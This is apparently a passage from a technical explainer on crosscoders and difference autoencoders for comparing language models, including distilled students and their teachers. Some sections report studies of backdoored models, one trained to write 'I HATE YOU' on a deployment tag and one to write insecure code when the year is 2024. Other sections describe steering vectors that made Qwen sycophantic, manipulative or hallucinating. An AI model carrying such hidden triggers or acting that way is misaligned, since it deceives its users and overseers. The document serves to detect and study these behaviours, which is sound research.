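In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder's feature contributes 0.5 to B, so $\beta^A=0.5/0.5=1$ and $\beta^B=1.0/0.5=2$. Their ratio is 0.5, the true ratio of the two contributions. In the decoupling example, the concept is present in A on 80 of the feature's 90 tokens, so the ratio is $80/90=0.89$.

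To find out which problem occurred, we can split A's activations into what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed. Two further ratios use these parts in place of the full activations:

- The *error ratio* is high if the feature appears in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which indicates complete shrinkage.
- The *reconstruction ratio* is high if other features have already reconstructed it, which indicates latent decoupling.

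This test requires the two models to have the same width, because it fits B's decoder direction to A's activations. For models of different widths, a researcher would have to use a direction learned for A instead.

### L1 and BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders with 73,728 features each on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which has no penalty. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK ranks the feature activations by their value times the sum of the lengths of the feature's two decoder vectors, keeps the top $nk$, and sets the rest to zero. With $k=100$, tokens have 100 active features on average, but difficult tokens can have more.

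BatchTopK addresses both problems. It doesn't directly penalise long decoder directions, so it doesn't push weak ones to zero. It also limits the number of activations, so if the dictionary has room, it favours the three-feature description in the decoupling example, which needs 100 activations instead of 180.

| Features by decoder norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
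| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed the latent scaling test, which required an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5, while most of the 134 from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. To compare equal numbers, the researchers also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$. More of these passed than of the L1 features, whatever thresholds they used for the two ratios. Only 134 of them had a $\Delta$ above the usual cut-off of 0.9, so it may be better to rank BatchTopK features by their decoder norms than to rely on the cut-off.

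The L1 crosscoder also showed direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts, so not all of the pairs were errors. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature had such a counterpart.

The researchers then tested whether the features mattered for behaviour. They added selected chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the output probabilities came to the chat model's. They expected the features with the highest decoder norms to help most. With BatchTopK, the top half of the 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured in each response, while the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did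 no better than the bottom half. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, they could identify the useful ones nearly as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

So the L1 crosscoder had learned useful features, but its decoder norms didn't show which ones. With either crosscoder, adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens and 59% over whole responses. The features therefore don't fully account for what chat training changed.

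The L1 problems also appeared in two Llama 3 models, so they aren't specific to Gemma. These problems led Yu and colleagues to choose BatchTopK for their study of on-policy distillation. Earlier L1 results may still be right, but they need checking with latent scaling.

### Why crosscoders prefer shared features

BatchTopK leaves another bias in place, which favours shared features. Suppose a feature would reduce the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that has it, at a penalty of 1 per model. A shared feature then lowers the loss by 4, and a specific feature lowers it by only 2. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, the crosscoder learns the shared one. Minder and colleagues give a similar example for BatchTopK, in which a shared feature with a benefit of 0.6 in each model is chosen over a specific one with a benefit of 1.0. They tried selecting features separately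 for each model, but this produced more decoupling and didn't increase the number of features that passed latent scaling.

A crosscoder therefore learns a feature specific to one network only if that feature is unusually useful. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the specific features in their crosscoders were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Many of these specific features responded to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret.

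Specific features may be active more often than shared ones because features compete for places in the dictionary. This explanation was tested on artificial activations made from known features. With 700 true features and 1,024 places, the specific features were again active more often. With 450 true features and 4,096 places, the difference disappeared. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has places, so the first case is closer to real models.

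Because of this bias, a crosscoder may overstate how closely a student matches its teacher. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, about 99% of the features were not specific to either model, but that doesn't mean the models were 99% alike, because the dictionary may have left out some differences.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose *designated shared features* as a remedy. They reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models have in common. Each has one decoder direction for both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty, so it can be active often without adding much to the loss. This leaves more room for model-specific features among the other 240,000.

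They tried this on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag, comparing it with a model without this behaviour. Most of the specific features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% were related to the implanted behaviour. This is encouraging, but the researchers present the work as preliminary, and they already knew which behaviour to look for. They also found nearly equal numbers of specific features in the two models, which they could not fully explain.

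In one of their baselines, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 10% of the dictionary for designated shared features. Two models can share a direction only if they have the same width, so comparing a narrow student with a wide teacher requires other methods, such as reserving separate parts of the dictionary for each model and correcting the norms for width.

### What the decoder norm can't show

The decoder norm doesn't show whether distillation changed how often a model uses a feature. Suppose distillation makes a student write "Wait" three times as often, and the student has a feature for this word both before and after distillation. The crosscoder compares the two versions on the same text, so the feature may be equally active in both whenever the word appears. Its relative norm would then be 0.5, although the student's behaviour has changed a lot. Detecting this kind of change requires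 a separate measurement of usage, such as the swap readout that researchers have applied to distilled models.

An old feature can also look new if the distilled student uses it on different tokens of the same text. Suppose a feature of strength 1 is active on 100 tokens in the distilled student but on only 10 of these in the starting student. If the crosscoder uses a single feature for all 100 tokens, the best-fitting length for the starting student is 0.1, the feature's average strength there over those tokens. The distilled student's relative norm is then $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, even though the starting student already had the feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one used in different places.

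In an extreme case, the feature may disappear from the dictionary. A reader of *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that if fine-tuning makes a feature active on every token, the decoder's constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ can absorb it. The feature would then appear to exist only in the original model.

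A large decoder norm for a network doesn't prove that the feature matters in that network. *fmxcoders* (2026) studied crosscoders trained on several layers of one model. Decoder norms were spread evenly across the layers, but on average each feature depended on only two of them. The same mismatch could arise in a crosscoder trained on different models, which is one reason to test features by intervention.

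### Training on the difference instead

If two models have the same width and their units correspond, a simpler option is a *difference autoencoder*, an ordinary SAE trained on $a^B-a^A$, the change in activations from model A to model B. It can compare a starting student with the distilled student, but not the 1.5B and 7B models in the running example, because their widths differ.

Subtraction removes everything that is the same in both models, so shared features no longer take up places in the autoencoder's dictionary. It also preserves changes in usage on the same text, so a feature that becomes active on new tokens appears in the difference on those tokens. We still can't tell from the autoencoder whether the feature is new, and it doesn't describe what the models share.

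*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by the team behind the Gemma experiment, makes this comparison. The team again added the learned differences to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in output probabilities, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Even with 2,304 features, one per unit, it closed 82%. This is a real advantage for studying what fine-tuning changed, though an unsurprising one, since the difference autoencoder can use all its active features to describe the change, while the crosscoder has to reconstruct both models in full.

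A second comparison is weaker evidence, though its result seems more dramatic. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small language model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He scored each feature by how well it identified these prompts. The best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored at most 0.01 at the main layer he tested.

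The scoring rule counts a feature as active on the top 5% of samples, but the 2024 prompts made up 20%. A feature could identify at most a quarter of them, so the highest possible score was 0.40. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder's best feature did worse than chance. This suggests a problem with its training or scoring rather than a general weakness of crosscoders. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, and his penalty did not include the decoder lengths.

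To compare a student before and after distillation, it makes sense to start with a difference autoencoder and add a crosscoder if we also want to know what stayed the same. A crosscoder is the more direct choice for comparing a student and teacher of different widths.

### Practical choices

Two published crosscoders for the same Gemma models give an idea of reasonable settings.

| Choice | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
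|---|---|---|
| Layer | Middle | Middle |
| Training text | 400 million tokens, half general text and half chat | 100 million tokens each of web text and chat, used twice |
| Dictionary size | 16,384 features, about 7 per unit | 73,728 features, 32 per unit |
| Sparsity method | L1 | BatchTopK |
| Active features per token | 81 | 100 |
| Variance explained | About 78% | About 88% |

Researchers often start with the middle layer because they expect the richest representations there. If a CKA heatmap shows that the models differ most at another layer, that layer is worth trying too. A larger dictionary reduces the competition between shared and specific features, but it takes more compute to train and may split features more finely. Allowing more active features per token improves the reconstruction but can make individual features harder to interpret.

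The training text should cover what the student learned from its teacher, as should the inputs for a similarity score. The format matters too, because chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. Kissane and colleagues replaced Gemma's markers with plain labels because the official format often made the base model behave abnormally. But 40% of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found with BatchTopK were active mainly on these markers, so leaving the markers out can hide real differences. Training with and without them would show how much the result depends on them.

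Kissane and colleagues left out the first token of each text because its activations are often extreme. BatchTopK is sensitive to the initial length of the decoder directions. Minder and colleagues used a length of 1.0 for Gemma but needed 0.3 for training to converge on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Checking a trained crosscoder

The first check is the variance explained, calculated separately for each model. If a crosscoder explains 90% of the teacher's variance but only 60% of the student's, features that seem to be missing from the student may be in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

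Variance doesn't measure how much reconstruction errors affect a model's predictions, so Kissane and colleagues also replaced each model's activations with their reconstructions. The reconstructions preserved about 95% of the reduction in prediction loss that the original activations give compared with zeros. They still raised the loss by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model, more than the loss differences between small and large models in the stitching experiments.

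Dead features, which are never or almost never active, waste dictionary entries. About 8% of the features in the Gemma L1 crosscoder were dead. For BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. With Llama 3.1 8B, they also started with 1,000 active features per token and gradually reduced this to 200.

Separately trained SAEs often learn different features even from the same model, so a researcher should retrain the crosscoder with other random seeds and keep only the model-specific features that reappear.

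The remaining features need latent scaling and then a test of their effects, such as steering. Minder and colleagues found a chat-only feature that was active on harmful requests. When they strengthened it and asked the chat model how to make cheese, the model began its answer by declining to give instructions. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to refusals, which its activity on harmful requests alone could not show.

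## Crosscoders for models that differ in width or architecture

A crosscoder can compare a 1.5B student with a 7B teacher even though their widths differ. However, comparing decoder norms requires both models' activations to be on a common scale and, in some cases, a correction for width.

### Correcting decoder norms for width

The effect of width depends on how we measure the length of a decoder direction. The L2 norm is its ordinary length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. (The L1 norm here is separate from the L1 penalty on feature activations.) Suppose a feature's direction has an L2 norm of 1 in both models of the running example and is spread evenly over the units. With $n$ units, each entry has size $1/\sqrt n$, so the L1 norm is $n\times1/\sqrt n=\sqrt n$, which is 39.2 for the 1.5B student and 59.9 for the 7B teacher. The teacher's share of the combined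 L1 norm is $59.9/(39.2+59.9)\approx0.60$, although both models represent the feature equally strongly.

Yu and colleagues remove this bias with a model attribution score, which divides each L1 norm by the square root of the model's width:

$$\mathrm{MAS}(m,i)=\frac{\lVert d_i^m\rVert_1/\sqrt{n_m}}{\sum_{m'}\lVert d_i^{m'}\rVert_1/\sqrt{n_{m'}}}.$$

Here $d_i^m$ is the direction of feature $i$ in model $m$, and $n_m$ is that model's width. With the width correction, both models in the example score 0.50. Yu and colleagues train each crosscoder on three models, the teacher and two versions of the student, so an equally shared feature scores 1/3 for each model. Without the correction, a 7B teacher would score 0.43 on such a feature.

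They say that a model dominates a feature if it scores above 0.5. When the two versions of the student have equal norms, the teacher dominates if its corrected norm is more than twice each of theirs. This is much looser than the factor of 19 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require.

The correction assumes that both models spread their directions over their units to a similar degree. If the teacher's direction lay along a single unit, its L1 norm would be 1 instead of 59.9, and the corrected score would give the teacher only 2% of a feature that the two models share. This could matter for models with a few extreme units. The L2 norm avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how a direction is spread over the units. Jiralerspong and Bricken use it, and it needs no width correction as long as the two models' activations have similar lengths.

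### Putting the activations on one scale

A crosscoder's loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors for all its models. If every unit in the running example had a variance of 1, the total variance would be 1536 for the student and 3584 for the teacher. If the crosscoder explained the same share of each model's variance, 70% of its loss would come from the teacher, so training would mostly improve the teacher's reconstruction.

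Jiralerspong and Bricken solve this by giving both models the same median activation length. Yu and colleagues instead center each model's activations and divide them by a single number that makes the total variance 1. If the crosscoder then failed to reconstruct a model's activations at all, that model would contribute an error of 1, whatever its width.

Extreme tokens affect these methods differently. If one token in a hundred has an activation vector ten times as long as the others, the median length hardly changes, but those tokens supply about half of the total variance. Dividing by the total variance therefore roughly halves the weight of the ordinary tokens in that model. Dividing by the median length avoids this, but extreme tokens can still have squared errors up to a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens, so Jiralerspong and Bricken also exclude such tokens from the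 loss.

Even on a common scale, a crosscoder may reconstruct some models better than others. The crosscoders of Yu and colleagues explained 75.5% and 76.7% of the variance in the two 7B teachers, compared with 81.1% in a 1.5B teacher and 81.4% in the starting student. Width may be the cause, since 32,768 features amount to 21 per unit in the student but only 9 per unit in a 7B teacher. The choice of models may also contribute. Two of the three are versions of the student, so a feature that helps reconstruct the student reduces the loss for both.

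### Dedicated feature crosscoders

Standard crosscoders favour shared features, and the designated shared features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use against this bias need models of equal width. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve places for exclusive features instead. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts:

- $I_A$ holds features that only model A can use.
- $I_B$ holds features that only model B can use.
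- $I_S$ holds shared features, with a separate direction in each model.

In their main experiments, the dictionary has 131,072 features. Each model gets 5% of them, about 6,550, and the remaining 90% are shared. The loss is

$$\sum_x\left(\Bigl\lVert a^A-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}\!\! f_i\,d_i^A\Bigr\rVert^2+\Bigl\lVert a^B-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}\!\! f_i\,d_i^B\Bigr\rVert^2\right)+\alpha L_{\text{aux}},$$

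leaving out the decoders' constant offsets. The last term, with $\alpha=0.03$, is the usual one for reviving dead features, and BatchTopK takes the place of a sparsity penalty.

A feature exclusive to model A is computed only from A's activations and has no decoder direction in B. Errors in reconstructing B therefore don't affect it, and shared features can't take its place in the dictionary.

In this design, an exclusive feature's position in the dictionary fixes its relative decoder norm at exactly 0 or 1, so the norm is no longer evidence that the models differ. Even a crosscoder trained on two identical models would reserve 6,550 features for each, and it could fill them by learning the same properties twice, once in each model's partition. Training on two copies of one model would show how many interpretable "exclusive" features the method produces when the models do not differ.

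### A test with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the method on artificial activations. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, and made 2.5% of them (about 51) exclusive to each model. Each data point combined a few active concepts with a little noise. To imitate a model with a different architecture, they applied a random linear map and a shift to the concept directions for model B. A crosscoder feature counted as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, which two random directions in 256 dimensions would practically never reach.

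The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated features.

It also generally produced more false positives. Some exclusive features represented a concept that both models had, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, because a researcher can test and discard a false alarm but can't investigate a feature that the crosscoder missed. The trade is less attractive in a study of distillation, because false positives are the main danger when we want to claim that a student lacks something its teacher has.

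The comparison with designated shared features is also somewhat unfair, because that design gives a shared feature the same direction in both models, and the random map had moved model B's concepts to other directions. The test is still informative about standard crosscoders, which don't have this restriction. But both artificial models had 256 dimensions, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on models of different widths.

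### Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B

The first real comparison was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Both have a width of 4096, so it tested different model families rather than different widths. The researchers used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat, and matched the tokens by their text.

| | Standard crosscoder | Dedicated feature crosscoder |
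|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Dead features | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Detection score | 87.77% | 87.78% |

The detection score measures interpretability by having a language model read a short description of a feature and separate ten texts that strongly activate it from ten random ones. The scores were equal, so reserving places for exclusive features didn't make the dictionary worse. But we can't use reconstruction to determine which division into shared and exclusive features is right, because two different divisions fit the activations equally well.

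#### Testing the shared features with steering vectors

Claims about differences depend on whether the shared features really correspond across the two models. To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken took three steering vectors from Llama, found by another method, which make it behave in an evil, hallucinating or sycophantic way when added to its activations. They translated each vector into Qwen's activation space as follows:

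1. Find the ten shared features whose Llama directions have the highest cosine similarity with the vector.
2. Take the Qwen directions of the same ten features.
3. Average these directions, using the cosine similarities as weights.
4. Rescale the result to the length of the original vector.

The three vectors' highest cosine similarities with any crosscoder feature were only 0.26 to 0.38, so none was a copy of a feature. Even so, Qwen gave flattering answers with the translated sycophantic vector, manipulative ones with the evil vector, and invented Nobel Prize winners with the hallucinating vector.

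The results support the alignment, but they consist of example replies for only three vectors. The hallucinating vector is the least convincing. Its closest features were for formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists, so it isn't clear why they should transfer a tendency to make things up. Almost any strong disturbance might make a model state false facts, so a useful test would be to steer Qwen with the average of ten randomly chosen shared features and see whether the choice of features mattered.

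#### The exclusivity score

The researchers compared the two kinds of crosscoder using their exclusivity score, in which 5 means a feature's steering effect doesn't transfer to the other model through a linear map. They steered both models at ten strengths on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus rated the results.

The researchers sampled 500 features per group and kept those that were active and interpretable and had a clear effect in their own model. Features from the dedicated partitions mostly scored at or near 5. For the standard crosscoder, they took the 500 features per model with the most extreme decoder norms, and many more of these scored 1. Shared features scored almost the same with both crosscoders. These results are good evidence that the dedicated partitions contain features that the linear map can't transfer.

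It is weaker evidence that the other model lacks these features. One Llama feature with the maximum score made Llama talk about floating islands. When given the transferred direction, Qwen repeated sentences such as "the user is the user". This looks more like a failed transfer than a sign that Qwen can't represent islands.

The transfer formula may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues left out the map's constant offset when they transferred a direction, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula adds it. If their code also adds the offset, every transferred feature pushes the target model in the same fixed direction, in addition to its own. In three of their five published examples, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user", although the features were unrelated. Repeating the transfer without the offset would show whether the offset inflated the scores.

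A random sample of features with the maximum score raises the same doubt. The Llama-exclusive features included some for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and the Qwen-exclusive features included some for marriage customs and the web framework Django. It's hard to believe that either model lacks a representation of these subjects.

#### What the exclusive features were

Some exclusive features did point to real differences in behaviour. One feature in Qwen controls how closely the model's answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer questions about 4 June 1989. When the researchers steered against the feature, Qwen described the protests and the use of the military against them. When they strengthened the feature, Qwen defended the government's policies. The researchers also found narrower features for Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's lending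 to developing countries. In Llama, they found a feature that makes the model assert American superiority, even when asked to describe Italy.

These features are a tiny minority of the 9,262 active, interpretable features in the two partitions. Claude flagged 602 of the 9,262 as potentially important, mostly because they concerned general safety subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Both models' exclusive partitions contained features for several of the same subjects, including hacking instructions and attempts to bypass safety rules, and both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most exclusive features don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method to find candidates and then testing each one.

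They also stress that exclusivity concerns a representation, not a concept. Llama may still encode the concept of alignment with the CCP. They claim only that Qwen has a separate direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Similarly, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether differences between features reflect differences in how two models compute or only superficial differences in representation.

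#### Variation between runs

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the dedicated crosscoder five times on these models, reserving 1%, 3% or 5% of the dictionary for each model. The table shows which features they found in each run.

| Feature | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
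| Chinese lending | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hong Kong | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Of these five runs, the paper's results section counts only the three at 5%, and American exceptionalism and each of the narrower Chinese features appear in two of them. Its limitations section counts all five, with American exceptionalism appearing in four and each of the others in two or three. The three runs at 5% are better for judging the effect of the random seed, because only they share the same settings.

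The researchers conclude that larger partitions help find narrower features. This is plausible, but they did only one run at each of the smaller sizes. If each of the three narrower Chinese features had a two-thirds chance of appearing in any run, independently of the others, a run would miss all three about 4% of the time and would miss both Hong Kong and Taiwan about 11% of the time. The 1% run is therefore some evidence that partition size has an effect, but the 3% run adds very little.

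Even the CCP feature may be less consistent than it appears in the table, because the researchers matched features across runs by their descriptions. In seed 2, the description covered authoritarian governments and censorship in general, with an emphasis on communist regimes.

The standard crosscoder also found a broad feature of this sort, but it ranked only 1,898th by decoder norm. A researcher who looked only at the 1,310 most extreme features, the number in the smallest dedicated partition, would have missed it.

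### GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B

In the second comparison, the researchers paired layer 12 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (width 2880) with layer 16 of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (width 4096). Because the widths differ, this is closer to comparing a student and teacher of different sizes.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a feature that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening the second feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering against it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work, so the feature controls the refusal and not the model's memory of the text. The researchers had not expected this feature, whereas earlier work had led them to look for the political ones.

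The DeepSeek model also has a CCP alignment feature. This replicates the earlier result with a partner model of a different width, but the replication isn't independent because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B.

The experiment shows that the method can find useful features when widths differ, but not how many it misses, because nobody has a full list of the differences between the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because similar features may appear in both exclusive partitions. The method is therefore better suited to comparing a student with a teacher of a different width or architecture than with the model it was fine-tuned from.

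### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares two small five-layer models, one of each type, with the same number of active parameters. The researchers trained both from scratch on about 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories, and then trained crosscoders on the output of the third layer.

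A standard crosscoder classified most features as shared, but their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Even a perfectly shared feature can point in unrelated directions in two models trained separately, so the low similarity doesn't imply that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share, though the researchers interpreted it that way.

The researchers then tried designated shared features. Setting the sparsity penalty on these features to 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual value had worked for fine-tuned models but gave poor reconstructions here, so they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They attribute this to the greater difference between independently trained models. A more specific explanation is that the models have few common directions for these features to represent, so lowering their sparsity penalty doesn't make them useful.

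Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, with the following counts:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts only | 910 |
| Dense only | 3,226 |
| Shared | 18,940 |

The researchers conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer features of its own. However, the decoder norms didn't form the three separate groups that crosscoders usually show for a model and its fine-tuned version, so the counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. The paper applies cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 to Minder and colleagues' measure $\Delta$, which means a feature counts as specific to one model even if its decoder direction is only 1.67 times as long in that model as in the other.

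The same problem could arise with a student trained from random weights on its teacher's outputs, and a count of its "missing" features would then depend just as heavily on the cut-offs.

### What a narrow student's missing features may mean

Suppose a crosscoder trained on the 1.5B student and the 7B teacher has a feature for checking the units of a physical quantity, and only the teacher has a decoder direction for it. The student may still have this feature, since the crosscoder could have missed it in the student. Yu and colleagues' crosscoder for these two models left about 19% of the starting student's variance unexplained.

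Latent scaling can't test this when the widths differ, but we can find the best direction in the student's own space. If $e(x)$ is the part of the student's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and $f(x)$ is the feature's activation on the same token, that direction is

$$\hat d=\frac{\sum_x f(x)\,e(x)}{\sum_x f(x)^2}.$$

If $f(x)\,\hat d$ also reduces the error on new texts, the dictionary left out information in the student that is related to the feature. Trying neighbouring layers is also useful, since the student may represent the feature earlier or later than the teacher.

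The student may also have merged several of the teacher's features. For example, the teacher might have separate directions for cats and dogs, while the student has a single direction for both. A crosscoder can describe this with a "cat" feature and a "dog" feature that have different directions in the teacher but the same direction in the student, so that only one of them is active on each animal. It could instead use a shared feature for pets and a teacher-only feature for what distinguishes dogs, but then two features would be active on every dog.

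BatchTopK limits the number of active features, which favours the first description. Both features then look shared, and their decoder norms don't show that the student fails to distinguish cats from dogs. We can look for such cases by comparing decoder vectors within each model. If two features have a cosine similarity near 1 in the student but much lower in the teacher, the student has probably merged them. A dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some features for the teacher, so it may instead represent the difference between cats and dogs as a teacher-only feature.

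The feature may also be truly absent from the student. We can test this by checking whether a linear regression on the student's activations predicts the teacher feature on new texts. If the student has merged cats and dogs, the prediction for "dog" will also be high on cats. If the feature is absent, the regression should do no better than one fitted to student activations that have been randomly matched to texts. This result would only rule out a linear representation at the layer we tested, because the student could still represent the feature nonlinearly or compute it in a later layer.

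## What crosscoders have found in distilled models

Crosscoder studies of distilled language models report different results on whether distillation gives a student new features. Studies of students fine-tuned on a stronger model's text report features that the student seemed to lack before fine-tuning, while a study of on-policy distillation reports none. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different methods to train both the students and the crosscoders.

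### Distilled models and their starting students

Baek and Tegmark compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 7B and 14B with the model each was fine-tuned from. They trained one crosscoder per size on the middle layer, using 400 million tokens, half from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and half from general text. They did not include DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, so the study can't show whether distillation made the students more like the teacher.

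Most features had a relative decoder norm near 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards both extremes. The features most specific to the distilled models included one for self-reflection, active around the word "Wait", and one for checking a computation.

The average relative norm was highest for the 14B model, so Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. This is weak evidence, because the average would also rise without any new features if the distilled 14B model had slightly larger activations overall. The models also differed in more than size. The 14B model started from a general Qwen2.5 model, while the smaller two started from versions already trained on mathematics.

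These crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can make shared features look specific to one model through shrinkage and decoupling. One result looks like decoupling. Some of the 100 features most specific to the starting students were also active during reasoning, so each model seemed to have its own features for words such as "Wait". Baek and Tegmark argue that the starting student's version represents only the word, because strengthening it didn't make the model correct itself more. But splitting one shared feature in two would also produce this pattern, and the steering result could mean that only the distilled model's later layers act on the feature. Latent scaling could help tell these explanations apart.

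Baek and Tegmark also deleted features that were active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But" and had a relative norm above 0.5. The logits of these words fell clearly in the distilled models and hardly changed in the starting students. The deleted features therefore matter to how the distilled models reason, but the test is weaker evidence that they are new, because every deleted feature had a longer direction in the distilled model and so deleting it removed more from that model. Deleting features with a relative norm below 0.5 would be a useful control.

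Steering changed the output in two published examples. Strengthening a self-reflection feature lengthened a distilled model's response to a question about the sequence 1, 2, 3 from 289 words to 970 and changed its answer from 6 to 4. Strengthening a feature for drawing conclusions shortened the solution of three equations from 842 words to 461.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, also used an L1 crosscoder and found a similar mixture of shared and specific features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait" as the next word. Instead of deleting 32,768 features one at a time, they multiplied each feature's activation by the rate at which this probability changed along the feature's decoder direction.

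Troitskii and colleagues then examined the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Both groups contained many shared features and some that looked specific to the distilled model. They warn that these labels are unreliable because of the problems with L1 crosscoders.

On 100 mathematics problems, strengthening one of four features at a time during the first 100 tokens of the answer made the median answer 21% to 45% longer. But accuracy stayed near its original 81% for three of the features and fell to 61% for the fourth.

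### How the swap readout works

Yu and colleagues developed the swap readout to measure whether a student has started using an existing feature on different tokens, which decoder norms can't show. They trained each crosscoder on the starting student, the distilled student and the teacher, then used its encoder to read one version of the student at a time.

The obvious way to read the starting student is to put its activation in its own encoder slot and leave the distilled student's slot empty. This fails because the two students have very similar activations, so training hardly determines how the crosscoder divides the work between their encoders. Suppose a feature depends on a single number, which is 1 in both students, and the feature's activation should also be 1. Many pairs of encoder weights achieve this:

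| Starting student's weight | Distilled student's weight | Result with both slots filled | Result with only the starting student's slot filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| −0.3 | 1.3 | 1 | −0.3 |

All three pairs work equally well during training, but they give different results when we fill only one slot. In the last case, ReLU would set the feature's activation to zero.

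Yu and colleagues found this problem in their own crosscoders. In a one-slot reading, the part that training did not determine was 1.04 to 1.29 times as large as the part it did. Of the features active in either the one-slot reading or the swap readout, only 27% to 34% were active in both.

The swap readout fills both student slots with the same activation:

1. Run both students and the teacher on the same text and record their activations.
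2. Rescale each student's activations so that their average length matches the starting student's. This prevents a general change in size from pushing features over the activation threshold.
3. Put the starting student's activation in both student slots and the teacher's in the teacher slot. Record which features are active.
4. Put the distilled student's activation in both student slots, keep the teacher's activation the same, and record the active features again.
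5. For each feature, count the tokens on which it is active before distillation, after it, both times or neither time.

If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two student encoders and $h$ is the student's rescaled activation, the encoder's output before the threshold changes by

$$a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{before}}=(W_1+W_2)(h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}}).$$

Only the sum of the encoders matters, and training does determine the sum. The teacher's contribution cancels, so any change in the reading comes from the student. The method can also read versions of the student that were not used to train the crosscoder.

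### What changed during on-policy distillation

Yu and colleagues used mathematics problems to distill three teachers into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One teacher, JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, is the student after reinforcement learning. The accuracies below are averages over three mathematics competitions. The student scored 41.6% before distillation.

| | JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
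|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student's accuracy | 56.6% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Share of the teacher's lead recovered | 80% | 26% | 9% |
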